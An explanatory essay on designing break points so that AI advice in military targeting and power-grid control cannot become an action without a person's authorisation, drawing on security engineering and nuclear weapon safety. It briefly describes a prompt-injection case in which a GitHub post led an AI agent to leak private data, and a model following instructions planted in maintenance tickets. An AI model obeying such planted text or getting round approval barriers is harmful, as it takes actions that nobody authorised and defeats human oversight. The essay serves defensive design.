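# Keeping AI advice separate from authority to act in military and infrastructure systems

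## Recommending, authorising and carrying out an action

Armed forces and the operators of power grids, waterworks and other infrastructure use software to make sense of more data than their staff could read. Some programs only sort and flag data. Others recommend actions, such as striking a vehicle or disconnecting a power line. Keeping AI advice separate from authority to act means building and running these systems so that a recommendation cannot, on its own, become an order that a weapon or machine will carry out. Designers of nuclear weapons, factories and computer systems developed partial solutions to this problem long before modern AI.

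A *decision-support system* is software that analyses information and recommends actions but is not designed to order them. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s, according to *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026). The early ones followed decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while recent ones learn patterns from data. Wood and colleagues place them on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making from the US Air Force officer John Boyd. The software assembles a picture from raw intelligence, then generates and ranks options. Acting falls to the *execution system*, the equipment and software that carries out an action, such as a weapon, a breaker or a valve. An *authorisation* is a decision by someone entitled to make it, expressed in a form that the execution system accepts. A *break point* is a place between analysis and execution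 that no action can pass without a separate authorising input. The *approver* is the person whose decision the break point requires.

An authorisation consists of a decision and the form in which it is given, such as a launch code, and either can occur without the other. The equipment responds only to the form, so a general's spoken approval will not launch a missile, but a program that enters a valid launch code will, even if nobody has decided to launch.

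### Two actions, step by step

A hypothetical truck-mounted rocket launcher parked beside a farm building can illustrate the standard targeting process. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) divides this process into six phases: setting the commander's objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing which weapons would work, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, planning and executing the mission, and assessing the result.

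The commander first decides what the strikes are for, in this case to stop rocket fire on a town. A drone films the farm and a receiver picks up radio transmissions nearby. An image-recognition model labels a shape in the video as a launcher. Another program matches the shape to the transmissions and puts it third on a list of forty candidates. Software has therefore determined what the shape probably is and how soon an analyst will look at it. The analyst studies the video and nominates the launcher as a target. Staff officers choose a weapon and estimate the harm to anyone inside the building, perhaps with more software. Planners, intelligence staff and military lawyers all contribute, but the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* treats targeting as a function of command, and the commander decides whether to authorise the strike. If the commander does, an order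 goes to an aircrew, who find the launcher, check that it matches the order and release a guided bomb. The bomb's software steers it down. Afterwards analysts study new pictures and judge whether the strike worked.

An ordinary bomb has no means of checking whether the commander has approved its release. It needs a release signal from the aircraft, which the crew supplies. The commander's approval therefore controls the release only through discipline, because the crew will not release the bomb without an order and nobody will give that order without the commander's approval.

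The time available also depends on the type of targeting. The Marine Corps manual gives deliberate targeting, which covers targets known in advance, a horizon of days or weeks. Dynamic targeting covers targets identified too late to include in the plan, and its horizon is hours. "On-call" targets fall between the two, because the staff plans the attack beforehand and triggers it when somebody locates the target. A launcher that keeps moving would fit this category well.

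The breaker example is also invented. A breaker is a switch built to interrupt the current in a high-voltage circuit. A storm brings down a transmission line, and the power it carried shifts at once, without anyone deciding it, to a neighbouring line, which now carries 112 percent of its rated load. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and if it touches a tree it will fail too and shift its load to other lines. Instruments in the substations report the overload to the control room within seconds. Software there works out the state of the whole network, simulates several remedies and recommends opening the breaker that feeds one industrial district, which would cut demand enough to end the overload.

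Up to this point, software has decided everything, including which remedies the operator will see. The operator, whose job carries the authority to switch, asks whether anything on that circuit must keep its power and whether a power station could reduce its output instead. The operator then selects the breaker on the screen and confirms. The control system sends a command to a small computer in the substation, which energises a coil to release a spring. The breaker's contacts separate in about a tenth of a second, cutting power to the district.

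This chain is shorter than the one for the strike, with only one person in it, who has minutes to respond. The recommendation and the command may well appear on the same screen and travel over the same network. In the strike, much of the separation between the list of forty candidates and the bomb comes from the number of people and offices in between. Not all of these steps were designed as safeguards, and a programme to speed up targeting could remove many of them without anyone noticing that a safeguard had gone.

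### How advice turns into an order

Both chains include a person who decides, but there are three ways a recommendation can still reach the machinery without anyone making a new decision.

The plainest way for a recommendation to become an action without a person's decision is for the software to send the command itself. An engineer might give the recommending program an account on the grid's control system to save operators some retyping, perhaps without anyone thinking of this as handing over authority, even though the account includes permission to switch equipment. In a weapon, changing a setting may be enough. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In manual mode, the system detects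 and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it independently.

A rule or a timeout can also turn a recommendation into an action. The control room might adopt the rule "open the breaker if the overload lasts two minutes", or "open it in sixty seconds unless the operator objects". Approving in advance any action that meets stated conditions is called pre-authorisation. Grids could not run without it, because protective relays have to open breakers within a fraction of a second of a short circuit, far faster than any operator could. But whoever wrote the rule decided without seeing the specific circumstances in which it would be applied.

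Military software comes close to the same arrangement. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir. Palantir says it automatically notifies users when conditions they have set are met. Such a notification is advice when it goes to an analyst, but a message with the same wording would be an order if it went straight into a drone's task list and concerned an on-call target whose attack the staff had already planned.

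Software's advice can also turn into action when a person approves it without judging it. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people can become passive approvers, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Even someone without this tendency would become a passive approver if they had to review two hundred recommendations in a short shift. This route is the hardest to detect from outside because the record contains a named person, a time and an approval, just as it would for a real decision.

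### The loop and the weapon

Public debate mostly describes these arrangements by the human's position relative to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human *on* the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human *out of* the loop, it acts without anyone supervising or stepping in. The sixty-second timeout puts the grid operator on the loop, even if the control room's manual uses a different term.

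The same machine can fit more than one of these categories. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) discusses the Altius, a drone that the US firm Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop", since it can fly the entire mission under supervision. But the firm's chief executive said in 2023 that once the drone has found a possible target, the operator makes the final call on whether to attack, which puts the operator "in the loop". By contrast, the V2U, a Russian munition that searches for its target in flight, can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no operator involved.

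A weakness of this vocabulary is that people rarely specify which loop they mean. A pilot who fires a homing missile is in the loop when choosing the target and out of it once the missile is launched. In the strike on the launcher, at least the analyst, the commander and the crew are in the loop, but the phrase doesn't indicate whether any of them examined the video carefully.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the Pentagon's policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop". The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, does not use it either. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".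 An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system designed to let the operator step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Just Security matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. This works as a first approximation, but the semi-autonomous category is broader than its name suggests. Such a weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator decides what to engage. The target can be a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model wherever it appears. Just Security describes a swarm of drones that sets off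 after a formation a patrol aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. It is unclear under the definition whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

### Software that chooses what to recommend

All of these definitions classify weapons. The directive explicitly excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and on the usual reading, a program that ranks targets is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's revision at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn read it this way in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They distinguish the decision to begin an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon, and they place decision-support systems in the targeting process. Humans then decide whether to proceed and pass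 the targets to the people who operate the weapons.

There is a decent case for drawing the line there, because a fault in a weapon can kill directly, while a fault in a target list has to get past a person first. But the argument depends on that person, and the definitions do not examine what happens at that step. In the rocket launcher example, the aircrew's bomb is semi-autonomous at most. That classification would stay the same if the image-recognition model had mistaken a farm truck for the launcher, and even if the careful analyst were also replaced by one who nominates whatever is at the top of the list. An operator would still have formally selected the target, and the classification does not depend on how the choice reached them.

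Like the US directive, the working description of autonomous weapons in the United Nations talks would not cover decision support, as SIPRI has noted. Just Security expects the strain from this gap to grow, because AI in the war in Iran was already advising on or automating parts of an attack that come before and after aiming and firing a weapon. A directive about weapons also gives a grid operator no guidance on the breaker.

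Blanchard and Bruun offer a more useful comparison, placing autonomous weapons and decision-support systems in a targeting cycle condensed to four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons appear only in the execution phase, while decision-support systems can appear in all four, although their use in setting goals is still largely aspirational. In the identification phase, decision-support systems reportedly build lists of people whose pattern of daily life resembles that of known suspects. During execution, they can track a target someone has already chosen. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does this by using phone location data to alert its operators when the target reaches a given place. Afterwards, decision-support systems can help assess the damage.

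Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also cause harm differently. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a civilian as a combatant will attack the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the same error in a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore limit the types of target, the area and the duration of operation, and add a way to switch the weapon off. For decision support, the important safeguard is the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the software's recommendations.

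Blanchard and Bruun call that second kind of harm indirect "in principle", a fair qualification because the harm is indirect only while the person in the middle is deciding something. If any of the three routes removes that decision, a wrong entry on a list causes the same harm as a wrong identification by an autonomous weapon, after a short delay. Because of the Patriot example, they doubt that a fixed line between the two kinds of system is very useful, at least during execution. They suggest looking instead at whether a system is connected to a weapon, what approvals the action needs, and how the controls are arranged.

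Keeping the authorisation of an action separate from its recommendation is a matter of engineering and procedure, whether the action is opening a circuit breaker or dropping a bomb. Which designs maintain that separation, and what burdens do they place on the people who have to work with them?

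## What makes a barrier binding

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Any of them might write a program that read files above their clearance, so each request had to be checked before the program could reach the file. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that compares every request with a list of what the user behind it may do. The properties that researchers worked out for protecting files apply to a break point with little change.

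### A gate on every route

Anderson required the mechanism to resist tampering, run on every request, and stay small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Security engineers call the second requirement *complete mediation*. For a break point, this means that every route to the action must pass through it.

Anderson's example of a failure was GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell's 635 computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. The operating system was not a reliable check itself, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify. Several teams that tried to break into it had succeeded.

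The breaker that feeds the industrial district has the same weakness if the control room's confirmation screen is only one way to open it. An engineer's laptop at the substation, the manufacturer's remote maintenance link, or a script that restores settings after a power failure may also be able to do so. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), explicitly extended complete mediation to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are also the times when staff have the best excuses for bypassing a control.

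Testing cannot prove that a break point covers every route. Anderson pointed out that when a team of friendly attackers finds no way in, the security of the system is still unknown. The mechanism therefore has to be small, and a large neural network cannot serve as the gate because nobody can examine everything it might do. A model could still warn the approver about a suspicious order, but the part that blocks or passes the command should be simple, such as a relay or a few hundred lines of code.

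### Defaults, keys and duties

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. One of them, *fail-safe defaults*, is that a system should refuse unless stated conditions for permission are met. They argue that if a designer's mistake makes the system refuse a legitimate user, the user will complain, but a mistake that makes it wrongly permit something may go unnoticed for years. At a break point, the system should therefore do nothing if a message is lost, a program crashes or an approver is absent.

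*Separation of privilege* means that a lock needs two keys. Different people, programs or organisations can then hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of bank deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. If one operator enters both codes at one workstation, the second code adds inconvenience but no protection.

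*Separation of duty* limits what each person may do based on what they did earlier in the process, whereas two people with two keys might still do the same job. David Clark and David Wilson brought the principle from bookkeeping into computer security in 1987. In a well-run company, the person who orders goods does not also confirm their arrival and approve the payment, so fraud requires at least two people to collude. In decision support, the principle means that whoever proposes an action, whether a person or software, may not approve it.

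### The confused deputy

A program can pass every check and still do something that no authorized person wanted. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story of this happening at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. Users could choose a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one day a user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

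The compiler had authority from two sources, the user's and its own, and could not specify which one it was using for which file. The failure involved no stolen password or skipped check. Hardy's colleagues first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the user hands the compiler a token for the output file. A user who knows the billing file's name but has no token for it cannot direct the compiler's output there.

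Suppose the grid's recommending program reads maintenance tickets and has an account that can open breakers. A contractor with no authority to switch anything writes in a ticket that a breaker should be open by noon, and the program opens it. Language models are especially prone to this because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* cites a demonstration from May 2025 in which a malicious post on GitHub, a site for sharing code, induced an AI agent to leak private data, which it was authorized to read, through a public page.

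Hardy's tokens tie permission to a particular file. An approval for a strike or a switching operation needs a stricter version of this called *binding*, in which the approval covers one exact action and fails if any detail changes. For the rocket launcher, the details would include the target, its location, the weapon and a time limit. Without the time limit, somebody could use Monday's approval on Thursday, after a family has moved into the farm building. Digital signatures can enforce binding in software, but people still have to choose which details the approval covers. If it specifies a position to the metre, it will lapse whenever the truck rolls forward, and the crew will soon ask for a looser approval.

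### Arrangements that only look like a break point

In the sixty-second timeout described earlier, the breaker opens unless the operator objects. This violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, because silence has the same effect whether the operator agreed, was on the phone or had a frozen screen. Strictly speaking, there is no break point, because nobody supplies an authorising input. Waiting can also be dangerous, as an overloaded line may sag into a tree. This is the best defence of the timeout, but it supports adding a separate safety controller, which would disconnect the line at a measured limit whatever the software recommended, rather than letting the recommendation become the command.

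If an officer approves fifty targets with one click and the software can still add or update entries afterward, the approval is not bound to a fixed list and can cover strikes that did not exist when the officer clicked. Freezing the list fixes this, but the officer is still making one decision about all fifty targets. If each entry has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.95 to the fiftieth power, or about 8 percent. The officer could instead accept or reject each entry separately, with unmarked entries counted as refused, but this would take much longer.

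The tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive is a harder case of the same problem, because the commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists. According to Just Security, hunting the tanks individually would arguably break the chain of human judgment. It is also unclear whether the commander would be responsible if an unlawful attack followed.

Standing permission, such as "the software may switch these four breakers all week", breaks complete mediation, because Tuesday's command reaches the breaker under Monday's decision and no approver sees it. It also breaks binding, since nobody approved any particular operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were already suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A nurse in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards,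 defended a similar shortcut for repeat doses by saying "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today", and such shortcuts last because this is usually true.

Pre-authorisation can be sounder if a separate device measures whether the conditions hold. But if the condition is "whenever the model is more than 90 percent confident", the model's output both recommends the action and satisfies the condition for it, so the advice has become an order.

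If a model holds the operator's login, complete mediation may remain formally intact, because the control system still checks every command and finds the credentials of someone allowed to issue it. But this breaks separation of duty, since the program that proposes an action also approves it. The log also records the operator's name, so investigators can't tell from it whether the operator or the model issued a command.

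Anderson's scheme assumed that the system could always reliably identify every user. He also wrote that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus, so it must be tamper-proof and fully testable. A model that can supply its own approvals is in effect exempt, and no large model comes close to meeting that standard. The problem is easy to fix here by giving the model its own account, which can read the state of the network and file proposals but cannot switch anything.

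The Altius drone is the hardest of these cases to judge. It can carry out a whole attack by itself, but an operator reportedly makes the final decision. Just Security attributes this restraint to "system design and standard operating procedure" but does not describe the design, which determines how good the barrier is. If a physical component withholds the arming signal until the operator's message arrives, the drone may have a real break point. If the restraint is a setting in a menu, it lacks tamper resistance, because anyone who can open the menu can remove the approval requirement.

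Some weapons have even weaker restraints. According to Just Security, militaries field certain fully capable systems as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Doctrine does restrain soldiers, and in the launcher example it was all that kept the aircrew from releasing the bomb without an order. But the bomb needed a person to release it, whereas a drone with its restraint switched off needs nobody. The temptation to switch it off is also strong, because when jamming cuts the radio link, a drone that waits for approval is useless, while the same drone with one setting changed can finish the attack. A government may decide that it wants this, but tamper resistance would at least ensure that someone senior made the change deliberately and that a crew under fire could not.

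### Two checks that fail together

Even at a break point with none of these faults, the approver can make mistakes. The usual remedy is to add a second check. How much it helps depends on its *independence*, meaning that a fault in the analysis does not also disable or mislead the check.

Suppose that over a long war the software wrongly nominates 10,000 farm trucks as rocket launchers, and that two reviewers each miss 5 percent of these errors, or 500. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer will miss 5 percent of the 500 that got past the first. That leaves 25 trucks, or 0.25 percent of the total. Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a drone camera that blurs in the heat. Those 50 trucks get past both reviewers. Each also misses 450 others for separate reasons, and about 20 of these will coincide by chance. The total is now 70, or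 about 0.7 percent:

0.1 × 0.05 + 0.045² = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007

So a small shared cause of failure nearly triples the number of wrong strikes. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause. In this model, a third reviewer adds little when the checks can fail for the same reason.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two checks | Missed by all of three checks |
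|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| A quarter | 1.39% | 1.26% |
| Half | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

With a tenth in common, no number of extra reviewers will bring the figure below 0.5 percent.

Separate authorship does not guarantee independence. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that each version was extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict.

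AI models share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The 60 percent figure comes from exam questions rather than tasks like analyzing drone video, so it should not be used in targeting calculations. Still,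 the trend gives no reason to expect better models to be more independent checkers.

A more general formula appears in the work of Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two checkers miss errors at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one experiment, 15 models judged the same true and false claims, and the errors in their written answers had a correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, two checks that each miss 5 percent of cases would both miss 1.4 percent, nearly six times the rate if their errors were independent. This is only an illustration, because the models in the experiment made errors in far more than 5 percent of cases.

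Buying the second model from a different developer helps very little. Gorbett and colleagues also judged claims by reading the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a buyer would learn much more from testing the particular pair than from checking that the developers differ.

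Such a test normally requires knowing the right answers, which a headquarters in wartime often doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues partly get around this by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. But this method misses a shared error if the models are consistent, for example if both always call the truck a launcher and deny that it is a truck.

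All these checkers looked at the original question. A second check that works from the first system's output has much less information. Suppose the second reviewer receives a set of coordinates, the label "launcher" and a small blurred image that the software has cropped from the video. The reviewer can catch a typing error by comparing the coordinates with those on the order. But if the model has mislabelled a truck, nearly everything on the screen follows from that mistake. For this kind of fault, the shared fraction is close to one, and the second check adds almost nothing, even if the reviewer is conscientious.

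Hospitals have the same trouble with double checks of medication. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses carried out more than 90 percent of the required checks but only about 1 percent fully independently. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. The review recommends that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's result. For the launcher, this would mean giving a second analyst the raw video and radio data and having the analyst write down what the shape is before seeing the model's label. That takes about as long as analysing the video did the first time, so a headquarters that bought the software to save analysts' time will be tempted to show them the label first.

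## Physical locks on nuclear weapons

In January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell as the aircraft broke up. One shattered when it hit the ground. The other's parachute opened, and it landed almost undamaged. Neither exploded, but engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, saw a problem. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that a bomb goes through much the same fall whether a crew drops it or a disintegrating aircraft loses it, so a sensor that measures the fall can't distinguish between the two. The weapon therefore had to require separate evidence that a person meant it to explode.

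On the earliest bombs, a crew armed the weapon by hand, swapping a green plug that kept the circuits safe for a red one that completed them. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material and the explosive into one unit that was always ready to work. They assumed that a fire would melt the soldered joints open, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. Later tests showed that cables, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in accidents and could let stray electricity through. Donnell counts 32 accidents in which a weapon's explosive burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion. In 1968 the US government required that future designs have at most a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident.

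Sandia's designs surround the critical parts with a barrier that keeps electrical energy out. A *strong link* is a switch in that barrier, built to keep blocking energy in a crash or fire. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails early, for example because its material melts at a known temperature. In a fire, the weak link should fail before the barrier does. But the weapon also has to work when a president orders its use, so the strong link needs a way to detect that order.

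### A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate

The solution was the *unique signal*, a sequence of 24 events, each of one of two types, A or B. Mueller, Spray and Cooper describe it in detail in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992). An A might be a long pulse of current and a B a short one, or they might be a push and a pull on a stiff cable. Inside the strong link, a partly mechanical device called a discriminator holds the correct order, typically as steel teeth. Each correct event moves the device forward one step. The first wrong event locks it in the safe position, and no later signal will free it. Mueller and colleagues compare this to a maze in which every wrong turn is a dead end and nobody can walk backwards.

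If an accident produced As and Bs like tosses of a fair coin, the chance of matching all 24 would be

(1/2)²⁴ = 1/16,777,216

or about 1 in 16.8 million. This depends on the lock-up. Suppose that the device reset itself after every mistake, and that a damaged circuit fed it one random sequence a second for thirty days. That would be about 2.6 million attempts, with a 14 percent chance that one of them matched. An older strong link did have a reset, because its users wanted to be able to reverse the process, and its pattern had 47 events for this reason.

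Sandia's engineers refused to rely on the coin-toss figure. A damaged weapon system has tendencies that come from its design, such as which wires lie side by side in a cable or how a computer program handles errors. Nobody can find out what all of these tendencies are, but as Mueller and colleagues put it, "unknown and unknowable in no way implies random." They give the example of a pattern with 23 As followed by one B. Against a fair coin it is as good as any other pattern. If the accident produces an A with probability p, however, the chance of a match is p²³(1 − p), which is highest when p is 23/24:

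(23/24)²³ × (1/24) ≈ 0.016

This is about 1 in 64, roughly 260,000 times the coin-toss figure. A pattern with twelve of each type avoids the problem. The chance of a match is then p¹²(1 − p)¹². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, that chance is at most (1/4)¹², which is the coin-toss figure of 1 in 16.8 million. Any bias towards A or B now makes a match less likely.

Equal numbers of A and B are not enough, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts could keep producing A, B, A, B and would always match an alternating pattern. The engineers therefore also balanced the pairs, so that each event is followed by A about as often as by B. For one such pattern, the formula in the 1992 report gives a worst-case probability of about 1 in 8 million that an accident would produce the 23 events after the first, if each event depends only on the one before it. In a real accident, events could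 depend on more of the earlier sequence, so further rules, based on engineering experience rather than proof, exclude symmetrical patterns, repeating patterns and runs of more than four identical events.

Cooper (2002) concluded in *Mathematical Aspects of Unique Signal Assessment* that even a well-designed pattern does not justify claiming a failure chance of 1 in 16.8 million for the whole safety system. Some accidents will have regularities that no rule anticipated, and a violent enough crash could damage the switch whatever signals reach it. The 24-event pattern leaves a margin for these risks. Mueller and colleagues allowed for a hundredfold or thousandfold loss of protection, and even a thousandfold loss would leave a failure chance of about 1 in 17,000, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000 for each safety subsystem.

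Two such subsystems have a one-in-a-million chance of both failing only if they fail independently. Sandia therefore gave each its own strong link and its own pattern, and checked that the patterns had no long stretches in common. Usually, a person supplied one signal and equipment that sensed the weapon's flight supplied the other. By the early 1980s, the goal was for people to start both signals.

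### A channel that nobody has to trust

The channel between the cockpit and the strong link consists of wires, connectors and computers, and engineers could not test how all of them behave in every possible crash. The unique signal makes such testing unnecessary if the channel carries one event at a time, handles every event the same way, and never stores any part of the pattern. Such a channel can still garble or invent events, but it is no more likely than anything else to produce the right 24 events in the right order.

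Cooper uses a roulette wheel to explain why sending the events separately matters. If a wheel has four sectors of unknown size, the chance of landing on a particular sector is unknown and may be close to 1. If a wheel has two sectors and somebody spins it twice, the chance of getting one particular sector and then the other can't exceed 1/4, however unequal the sectors are, because making one more likely makes the other less likely.

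The rule against storage is easy to break by accident. On some aircraft, crews entered eight keystrokes, which software expanded into the 47-event pattern. This was convenient, but eight such keystrokes allow only 4.3 billion sequences, while 47 events allow about 141 trillion. The software was filtering out most of the wrong sequences, which would have locked the strong link safely. Mueller and colleagues preferred a separate component, such as a memory plug or a card, that holds the whole pattern and stays out of the machine until an operator inserts it. They also offered a test for hidden storage, which is to list everything that would have to change if the pattern changed. Any part of the channel on that list contains some information about the pattern.

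An engineer could apply the same test to any break point, and AI would often fail it. A language model that repairs garbled commands before passing them on must contain some information about what a correct command looks like. Sandia's engineers ruled out a much simpler version of this, a lookup table that "corrected" unclear events into whichever type came next in the pattern. The better such a component is at repairing commands, the weaker the evidence a valid command at the far end gives that a person sent a valid one.

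### A lock against people

The pattern of a unique signal is usually unclassified, because the signal guards against accidents such as fires, and keeping it secret would not make an accident less likely to reproduce it. Mueller and colleagues wanted seals and covers on the controls, but only to stop a "friendly fiddler", not a determined adversary.

A *permissive action link* is a coded lock that keeps unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) traces the history of these locks from public records. Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces, and Congress doubted that American control over them was firm enough. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. They would also guard against terrorists, enemy troops who captured a weapon, and American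 officers acting on their own. According to Bellovin, recent codes have six or twelve digits, and a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries.

Only the six-digit code protects against a thief, because it is secret and the number of guesses is limited. The unique signal has 16.8 million possible sequences, compared with a million possible codes, but it does not stop someone who has the pattern and the means to send it.

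AI software can send a dangerous command by accident or because it has learned the command. Suppose a grid's breakers obey only a long command designed so that stray data would almost never match it. This would protect the grid from a crashed program that fills the network with nonsense. It would not stop an advisory program that has read ten years of control-room logs, because the logs contain thousands of valid commands and the program can reproduce one exactly. The program could do this without bad intentions, for example if its task were to relieve an overload and it treated the command as the next step.

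To guard against such a system, the approver needs to hold something the software can't read or copy, such as Sandia's separate component or a secret code. The code has to stay out of the software's reach permanently, which is hard if the software also searches the office's files.

### Two people and one president

American rules for nuclear weapons also require *two-person control*. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another launch centre normally has to do the same.

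The Soviet Union relied even more on people. It declined the United States' offer of permissive action links in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", in a phrase Bellovin quotes. Under its system, the military, the KGB and a political officer had to act together.

The crews can't see who gave the order, so they rely on *message authentication*, a check that a message came from the person it names and that nobody has altered it. The president carries a card with codes that prove the president's identity to the military command centre. The centre then sends a formatted order, and the crews compare characters in it with codes they keep locked up. Unlike the code of a permissive action link, which unlocks a weapon, these codes authenticate an order. Bellovin suspects, without proof, that the US National Security Agency invented digital signatures while working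 out how to authenticate arming codes. The weakest component may be the card. President Carter's once went to the cleaners with his clothes, and the FBI took President Reagan's by mistake after a gunman shot him in 1981.

In the United States, the president alone may order the use of nuclear weapons, and none of these safeguards requires anyone else to agree. Duties are separated between the president, who gives the order, and the people who carry it out, whose job is to check that it is genuine. Officers can refuse an illegal order, but an underground launch crew has very little time and no information with which to judge whether an order is legal.

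### Always and never

Nuclear weapons are supposed to work whenever the president orders their use and never otherwise. These aims conflict because a lock that blocks an unauthorised launch may also block an authorised one if someone loses the code or a bomb destroys the headquarters that holds it. The US military opposed these locks, called permissive action links, partly for this reason and partly because officers resented the suggestion that they were untrustworthy. Bellovin reports that the generals changed their minds when they saw that locked weapons could go closer to the front, since the Soviet army could not use any it captured. Even so, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no such lock in 1974, and controls of this kind reached submarine missiles only by 1997.

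The best-known story about this conflict comes from Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy. He said that Strategic Air Command installed the coded locks Washington wanted on Minuteman missiles, then set the code to eight zeros so that no crew would ever lack it. Bellovin repeats the claim, but the Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile. The public record doesn't settle the matter, so Blair's account should probably be treated as one informed witness's memory.

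If Blair was right, the locks would have passed any inspection that checked only whether they were installed. The organisation that had to use them also chose the code, and it cared more about the weapons always working when ordered than about preventing unauthorised use. A drone unit whose radio link keeps failing has the same motive to leave its approval code on a note beside the screen. The person who sets the secret at a break point should therefore not be someone the delay inconveniences, or at least somebody else should check the secret regularly.

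### A valid order and a false alarm

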